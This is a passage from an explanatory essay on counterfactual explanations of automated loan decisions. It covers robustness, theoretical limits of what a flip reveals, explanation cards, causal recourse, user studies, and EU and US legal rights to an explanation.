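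The proof that the game settles near an optimum requires a solver whose answer is always within a known margin of the best one. For neural networks, Jabbari used a local solver that doesn't meet this requirement, so the evidence there comes from experiments. No method of this kind can protect an applicant from a model outside the set.

### Leaving a margin

Even if the model stays the same, people rarely carry out advice exactly. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a recommended raise of £5,342.04, which hardly any employee could arrange to the penny. Suppose the refused applicant aims for the lender's recommended savings but misses by a normally distributed amount, typically £1,000 in either direction. Her chance of another refusal under the original model then depends on how far the target is past the boundary.

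| Recommended increase in savings | Chance of another refusal |
|---|---|
| £10,000 (the minimum) | 50% |
| £11,000 | 16% |
| £12,000 | 2% |
| £13,000 | 0.1% |

Researchers call this chance the invalidation rate, and some methods let the applicant set it. This is sensible because she knows better than the lender whether a lower risk is worth saving another £1,000.

For a linear model, moving further past the boundary always gives more protection. In a complex network, a high score may not be enough, because the changed input can lie on a narrow peak with low scores close by. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* proposes searching for inputs where the score is high and also changes slowly. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduces a method that requires high scores at neighbouring points as well. The method gives a lower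 limit on the probability that the flip will survive retraining, provided the new network behaves much like the old one near the input.

Other methods give certainty under a stricter assumption. They check every network whose weights differ from the current ones by at most a set amount, and accept a counterfactual only if it leads to the desired decision in all of those networks. A retrained network may well fall outside that limit.

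Jiang and colleagues list 35 methods, of which 18 address changes to the model, 9 imprecise execution, 5 changes to the input and 3 model multiplicity. A method that protects against one of these problems may not protect against another. Applicants usually have to change more to follow robust advice, although several robust methods have found smaller changes than ordinary methods did, probably because the ordinary searches had missed the smallest change. None of the studies in the survey tested whether people notice or care about the difference.

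### What a flip rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, set retraining and rival models aside and ask what a flip reveals about the same model's output on other inputs. They begin with what the reader already knows. Let F be the set of all functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees, or all differentiable functions, whose scores change smoothly. The actual model is f and the original input is x₀. Once the reader learns the model's score for x₀, only the functions that give the same score remain:

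F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

The explanation narrows this set further, to the functions for which it is also true:

F_explain = {g in F_predict : the explanation holds for g}

If the explanation is a flip at the changed input x_C, then F_explain contains the functions that give x_C a different label from x₀.

A flip always rules out some models, but this may be of little use for predicting other decisions. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that an income of £50,000 with savings of £15,000 would have led to approval. This rules out every model that refuses that exact combination. But if income and savings can take any value, the probability that another applicant has those exact figures is zero.

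Günther and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, based on the list of scores that a function gives to n other cases drawn at random. The explanation is informative for samples of size n if there is a probability above zero of drawing cases for which some list of scores is possible under F_predict but not under F_explain. If the two sets almost always allow the same lists, the explanation is uninformative, because it doesn't let the reader exclude any pattern of behaviour that was possible before. A method is fully uninformative for F if its explanations are uninformative for every model in F, almost every input and every sample size.

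The theorem on counterfactuals concerns models whose scores range from −1 to 1, with the sign of the score determining the label. It assumes continuous features and data that could fall anywhere in the input space. It has three parts:

- A valid flip that need not be the nearest one is fully uninformative if the model may be any decision tree of unlimited depth, any continuous function or any differentiable function.
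- Such a flip is informative if the model is a decision tree of at most a known depth. It is also informative if the steepness of the score has a known limit and the explanation reports the score at the flip.
- A provably nearest flip is informative for all the sets of functions in the first part.

The first part holds because these functions are flexible. For any finite sample of other cases, we can change any function in F_predict so that x_C gets the other label, altering it only in a tiny region around x_C that contains neither x₀ nor any sampled case. The new function belongs to F_explain and gives every sampled case the same score as before. The explanation therefore rules out no list of scores that functions in F_predict could give the sampled cases.

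Shallow trees lack this flexibility. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, so its label can change at most three times along a straight line. Some arrangements of other cases use up all three changes and leave none for the flip, so the explanation rules them out. This information can be very weak, because for a tree of depth 10, which can have 1,024 leaves, the arrangement in the proof involves at least 1,023 other cases.

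The reader can infer more from a flip if they know a limit on how steeply the score can change. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance, every input closer to x_C than |f(x_C)|/L has the same label as x_C. With a score of 0.4 at the flip and a limit of 0.2, every input closer than 0.4/0.2 = 2 has the same label. If the explanation leaves out the score, the reader can't rule out a score of 0.0001, which would guarantee the same label only within a distance of 0.0005.

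A provably nearest flip instead shows that every input closer to the original input x₀ than the flip must have the original label. It doesn't establish a similar region around the flip itself. For a continuous model, the nearest flip is on the decision boundary, where the score is zero, so the limit on steepness doesn't guarantee the labels of inputs around it. A refused applicant given a nearest flip learns which similar people the model would also refuse, but not whether she would still be approved if she departed slightly from the advice.

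### How much of the space a guarantee covers

Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, the original input is at 0.5 on each, and the nearest flip is 0.5 away. The known region is then a ball of radius 0.5, and its share of the space shrinks quickly as the number of features grows.

| Number of features | Share of the space inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.000002% |

If a million applicants were spread evenly through the space with 20 features, the expected number inside the ball would be about 0.02. But real people with similar incomes tend to have similar savings and debts, so a ball around a real person may contain many others. Still, even a flip proven to be the nearest, which is often hard to prove, can leave almost all of a complex model's behaviour undetermined.

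Many tools search for the smallest change to a single feature, such as income, that flips the decision. This does not give the guarantee of a nearest flip, because it shows only that smaller changes to one feature at a time would leave the decision the same. A random case almost always differs from the original in more than one feature. These explanations are therefore also uninformative for the same flexible functions.

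Collecting more flips doesn't help either. The function in the proof can be changed in many tiny regions as easily as in one, so Günther and colleagues could extend the result to any finite number of explanations. They also prove similar results for other popular methods, so switching from counterfactuals to feature weights doesn't avoid the problem. SHAP values, for example, are uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative once the depth has a known limit.

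In these theorems, "uninformative" means that the reader can exclude nothing with certainty. A flip may still be useful evidence. A developer who has worked with many credit models may reasonably expect approval to extend some way around a flip, and will often be right. The theorems don't cover such probable conclusions, which Günther and colleagues leave to future research. They consider explanations without guarantees acceptable for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

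The functions in the proof are also worst cases, and a trained network may be much simpler than the most complicated function it could represent. The earlier test of DiCE provides some evidence for this, since a few counterfactuals were enough to approximate a model near the original input. But the person who receives an explanation can't tell from the flip alone whether the model is simple, so someone has to check this and report the result.

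The results also apply only to tabular data, and they depend on the assumption that features are continuous. If every feature is a yes-or-no question, as for Rosa and Tom, other applicants may share the exact combination of answers in the explanation, and the flip then shows what the model decides for them too. Nobody has yet worked out the corresponding theory for text and language models.

### Explanation cards

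Since a bare flip can leave so much open, the lender could supply the missing information along with it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose a short text that accompanies each counterfactual and states where it holds. Their example is a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. In doing so, she relies on the first two of these assumptions, and may also make the third:

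- Monotonicity: going beyond the target does no harm, so a balance of $16,000 would also be enough.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the advice still works if other features change a little along the way, such as her age.
- Stability around the input: people with similar data could succeed by making the same change.

None of these has to be true. In a random forest of 20 trees trained on US income data, increasing the working hours beyond the recommended number reversed the decision again. The counterfactual was valid, but the approved region around it was small and irregular.

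According to the card paper, if the model may be any continuous function, a counterfactual is informative when it comes with a known region of stability around either the flip or the original input. Monotonicity in one feature is not enough by itself to make a counterfactual informative, because it fixes the label only along a line, and a random case almost never falls on that line.

One of the cards concerns a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data. The tree refused a loan to an applicant without savings, and the counterfactual was to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, the advice works for any savings above 100 marks as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and housing and other loans make no difference. But changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal.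 The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

The condition about the checking account is the most useful part. Someone who opens a savings account might easily open a checking account on the same visit to the bank, and the counterfactual alone doesn't show that this could lose them the loan. A card for a different model, which predicts income, shows that the model isn't monotonic. The advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25, but the card guarantees the result only if the person doesn't go on to a higher degree.

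For a decision tree, the program can read these regions directly from the thresholds. Every leaf is a box in the space of features, and everyone in the same box gets the same decision, so the box that contains the counterfactual is its region of stability. To find the region around the applicant, the program shifts that box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps the applicant's box. Everyone in the overlap is currently refused and would be approved after making the same change.

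A leaf may be smaller than the full region in which the decision stays the same, because a neighbouring leaf can have the same label. The card is then correct but more conservative than necessary. Large forests and neural networks have no single set of boxes to read off, so a lender would need a separate method to prove that every point in a region gets the same label.

The region may also turn out to be tiny. Günther and colleagues see it as an advantage that the card would show this, since the applicant would then know not to rely on the advice. They have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings in practice. The guarantees also hold only for the model the program used to compute them, so the 32-year-old who returns after two years would need a new card if the model had changed.

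## Can the person affected use such an explanation?

People who receive a counterfactual explanation may want to understand the decision, challenge it or get a better one next time. Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations for all three purposes and argued that none requires describing a model's internal logic. But getting a better decision also depends on the world outside the model, because people who change one part of their lives usually change other parts too.

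### From a profile to a plan

Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a bank refusing a software engineer a mortgage. She could ask what profile would have got her the loan, and what actions would have given her that profile. A counterfactual explanation answers only the first question.

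The usual search for an explanation treats every feature as something that can change by itself:

min over δ: dist(x + δ, x), subject to h(x + δ) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the person's data, δ the set of changes, and h the model's decision. To recommend an action, Karimi and colleagues solve a different problem:

min over a: cost(a; x), subject to h(x′(a)) ≠ h(x)

The letter a stands for an action, such as finding a better-paid job. Its cost is the effort it takes, and x′(a) is the person's whole profile afterwards, including any side effects. Working out x′(a) requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others.

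The lender's two-feature model calculates a score of 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 4, with income and savings in thousands of pounds. It refused an applicant with an income of £50,000 and savings of £5,000, who scored −1. To reach the threshold of 0 by changing one feature alone, she needs another £20,000 of income or another £10,000 of savings. But if each extra £1,000 of yearly income also adds £300 to her savings by the time she reapplies, it raises her score by 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so she needs a raise of only £12,500 rather than £20,000.

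The side effect can also change which action is easiest. Suppose that saving £1,000 takes this applicant one and a half times as much effort as raising her income by £1,000. If the features are independent, saving is easier, because it takes 15 units of effort and the raise takes 20. With the side effect, the raise takes only 12.5 units, so it becomes the easier option.

Side effects can also lower her score. If the better-paid jobs are in an expensive city, each extra £1,000 of income might reduce her savings by £200. After a raise of £20,000, her savings would fall to £1,000 and her score would be −0.4, so the lender would refuse her again. The explanation was still valid, because it described someone with a higher income and the same savings. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual with all other variables held constant. They also suggested calculating a change in income together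 with a change in career, so that the explanation describes a realistic situation.

Someone has to supply the causal model, though, and Karimi and colleagues point out that observational data alone can't establish one. In the lender's records, people with high incomes may have high savings because they put part of their pay aside, or because rich families help with both careers and savings. A raise would bring extra savings only in the first case. Most methods in the survey, which covers more than 50 papers, produce explanations rather than recommendations. A lender without a trustworthy causal model can still tell applicants which profile would have succeeded, but it shouldn't present that profile as a plan.

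### Winning approval without becoming a better risk

Even an action that reliably wins approval may not improve the outcome the lender cares about. Suppose 90% of borrowers who pay their bills by direct debit repay their loans, compared with 70% of other borrowers. The lender's model uses only this feature and approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80%. A refused applicant could flip the decision in five minutes by setting up a direct debit. But if direct debits are only a sign of careful habits, this would get her the loan while leaving her chance of repaying at 70%.

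The advice also stops working if enough people follow it. Suppose 100 borrowers have always used direct debits and another 200 set them up because the lender told them to. About 90 of the first group and 140 of the second will repay, or 77% of the 300. When the lender retrains its model on these borrowers, a direct debit is no longer enough for approval. The lender will then reject the next applicants who use direct debits, including careful ones who set them up without being told to.

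*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) responds to the first problem by recommending only actions that improve the outcome the model is meant to predict. If the 200 borrowers had learned to budget and set up direct debits as a result, their chance of repaying might have risen to 90%. About 270 of the 300 borrowers would then have repaid, and the retrained model would still have approved people like them.

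König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) studied the second problem mathematically in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They found that recommendations to change features that don't cause the outcome can become invalid when people follow them, and they advise recommending changes only to features that do cause it. This also requires causal knowledge, and it usually makes the advice more demanding. For example, learning to budget takes longer than filling in a form.

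The same restriction should not apply to the explanation. The model refused the applicant because she had no direct debit, and a lender that mentioned only budgeting would hide that reason. She needs to know it to understand or dispute the decision, even if advising her to set one up would be unwise.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer tested counterfactual explanations in an online game called Alien Zoo, which Kuhl describes in the AIhub interview *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023). In each round, players chose a combination of plants to feed a pack of aliens. A machine-learning model then determined whether the pack grew or shrank, and the players had to work out a good diet.

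At regular intervals, one group of players saw a choice that would have produced a better result, a second saw a choice that would have produced a worse one, and a third saw both. A fourth group received no explanations. Over the course of the game, players who saw only better alternatives came to produce the most aliens, followed by those who saw both kinds. Players who saw only better alternatives could also tell relevant plants from irrelevant ones significantly better than those who saw only worse alternatives.

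However, all the groups rated their experience similarly afterwards, including the players who had received no explanations. Kuhl suggests that better alternatives may have increased players' motivation and satisfaction because they fit the players' goal, but the ratings don't show greater satisfaction. A simpler possibility is that a better alternative gives players a diet to copy, while a worse one only shows them what to avoid.

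For a refused applicant, any change that wins approval is a better alternative. Wachter and colleagues also want people to receive explanations of favourable decisions, such as "If your savings had been £3,000 lower, we would have refused the loan." Results from the game suggest that people may learn less from this second kind of explanation. But the players could try again every round, and Kuhl says it is still unclear whether the results hold in more realistic settings.

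In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which state why a decision happened without saying what would have changed it. They asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Participants predicted more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but not more accurately than with causal explanations. Even so, they found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. They also understood explanations about categories more easily than explanations about quantities.

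In that experiment, trust increased but accuracy did not. Hong and Roth found that language models' explanations of their own answers also made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. In Alien Zoo, by contrast, the explanations had a real benefit that the ratings did not reflect. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers which ones they liked could therefore easily choose badly.

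Other forms of explanation may work better than a single changed profile. A regional counterfactual gives a range of values that would lead to approval, such as savings between £15,000 and £20,000. Günther and colleagues, whose explanation cards tell applicants where a counterfactual holds, cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues that found regional counterfactuals easier to understand. In Mertes and colleagues' experiment on forged documents, people also benefited from learning which features made no difference. These experiments measured understanding, performance and opinions, not whether a refused applicant who receives such an explanation is more likely to succeed next time.

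### The right to an explanation in Europe

In their 2017 paper, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet the information that the agency later gave her indicated that her credit standing was very good. The agency explained the assessment only by saying that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

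An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that the agency should disclose at least

- the data it had used about CK, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula behind the score,
- the value she had received for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

With the intervals, CK could have worked out which changes to her data would have raised her score. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so CK could check whether the information was accurate.

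The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, mainly so that they can express their point of view and contest the decision. However complex the system is, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

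The Court of Justice of the European Union also said in the judgment that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This allows counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. The judgment doesn't specify how many variations a company should describe, or whether it has to find the smallest one.

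A single counterfactual might not satisfy the rest of the judgment. Suppose the agency's score depended on date of birth, address and sex, and it told CK only that she would have passed with a different address. Even if that were true, she would not learn that her age and sex had also counted, and she might want to object to those. The counterfactual would also have to come from the assessment that led to the refusal, not from the favourable score she received later, because the Court held that the agency must explain how it arrived at the actual result.

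Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person or organisation makes using an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them significantly in a way they consider harmful to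 their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which includes credit assessment. Article 86 excludes one category on that list, critical infrastructure.

Article 86 doesn't mention what would have changed the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A company might meet the article's literal wording by stating that the decision was based mostly on a credit score and that the applicant's score was low, which would give the applicant very little to challenge.

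The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force a week earlier, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The postponed rules now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

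The section that defines which systems are high-risk has been postponed, but Article 86 has not. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right to an explanation before then. An applicant could reply that the legislators kept Article 86's original date and that Annex III already lists credit assessment. The applicant's reading gives that date some practical effect, but the text allows both readings.

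The new right may also add little for people whom the GDPR already protects, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't provide it. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, its practical effect is likely to be limited for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. The right could matter most where a bank employee makes the final decision after seeing a score. The GDPR may change, since the European Parliament was still considering a draft reform in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*.

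### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long entitled people to a statement of the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit or takes certain other adverse actions, whether or not the lender uses AI. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

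These reasons don't have to be counterfactual. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender cite the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

In the first example of a refused loan, the applicant scored 8 points below average because of her savings and 5 because of her income. An adverse-action notice could therefore list "savings" and "income" as the reasons. Both are accurate, and they might help her notice that the bank had recorded the wrong income. But she would not learn from them that she would have got the loan with another £2,000 in savings.

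### Can an explanation after the fact justify a decision?

One argument for counterfactuals is that the alternatives are hard to understand. Wachter and colleagues note that a model's internal state can consist of millions of interacting variables, which nobody could usefully convey to a layperson. A counterfactual instead describes how the decision depended on facts about the person, which they already understand.

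Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, doubt that explanations produced after a decision can do what people expect of them. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make an action right. A good explanation should supply motivating reasons, but they argue that explanation tools supply at most a rationalisation, meaning reasons that fit the decision without having produced it.

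Their main targets are LIME and SHAP. A refused loan applicant, Steve, might learn from LIME's linear approximation of the lender's model that he would have received the loan if his income had been 10% higher. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a different approximation, because a straight line can follow a curved decision boundary closely at one point but not everywhere.

This objection is strong against counterfactuals read off a substitute model, which may be false of the real one. It is much weaker against a counterfactual checked by running the real model on the changed input, because that counterfactual is true even if it reveals nothing about the model's internal computation. However, a decision usually has many valid counterfactuals, and the company chooses which ones to disclose. If a change in either savings or sex would have led to approval, a lender could mention only the savings.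 The explanation would then be a rationalisation even though every statement in it was true.

Babic and colleagues also argue that even a perfect explanation can't make a decision right. They imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donated organs that uses sensible criteria, except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Understanding this system would make people trust it less. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although scientists don't fully understand how it works. They conclude that a model deserves trust if it is reliable and if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms. They compare this to an appeals court, which checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover the judge's true motives.

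An explanation isn't a justification, but the sports car example shows why patients need explanations. A patient who learns that she would have received an organ if she had driven a different car has excellent grounds for a complaint. Without that information, she might never suspect that the car mattered. And if the hospital had recorded the wrong car, a general justification of the system wouldn't help her.

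A counterfactual is less useful for showing that someone was treated unfairly compared with other people. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that judging fairness requires information about how a system applies its criteria across a population. Suppose a lender tells one applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough and tells another, whose circumstances are otherwise the same, that he needed £50,000. Neither applicant can see the difference from their own letter, so a regulator or researcher would have to compare many decisions to find it.

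Taylor accepts that explanations can be valuable, and says they identify factors that made a difference to the decision. But she argues that the purposes people want explanations for often require information that is difficult or impossible to get from opaque systems. She therefore recommends judging such systems by their outcomes, for example through audits. Judging outcomes is a better way to find discrimination that no single explanation would reveal, but it is a poor substitute for an explanation when someone has a mistake in their file, because a system can produce fair results overall and still treat that person wrongly.

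An explanation can also be useful when the person can't change anything. In 2020, automated calculations replaced final exams for many school students in the United Kingdom. They took into account each school's expected performance, so students at underperforming schools received lower grades. Those students couldn't have used the explanation "You would have received a higher grade at a different school" to improve their grades, but they would have known exactly what to object to.
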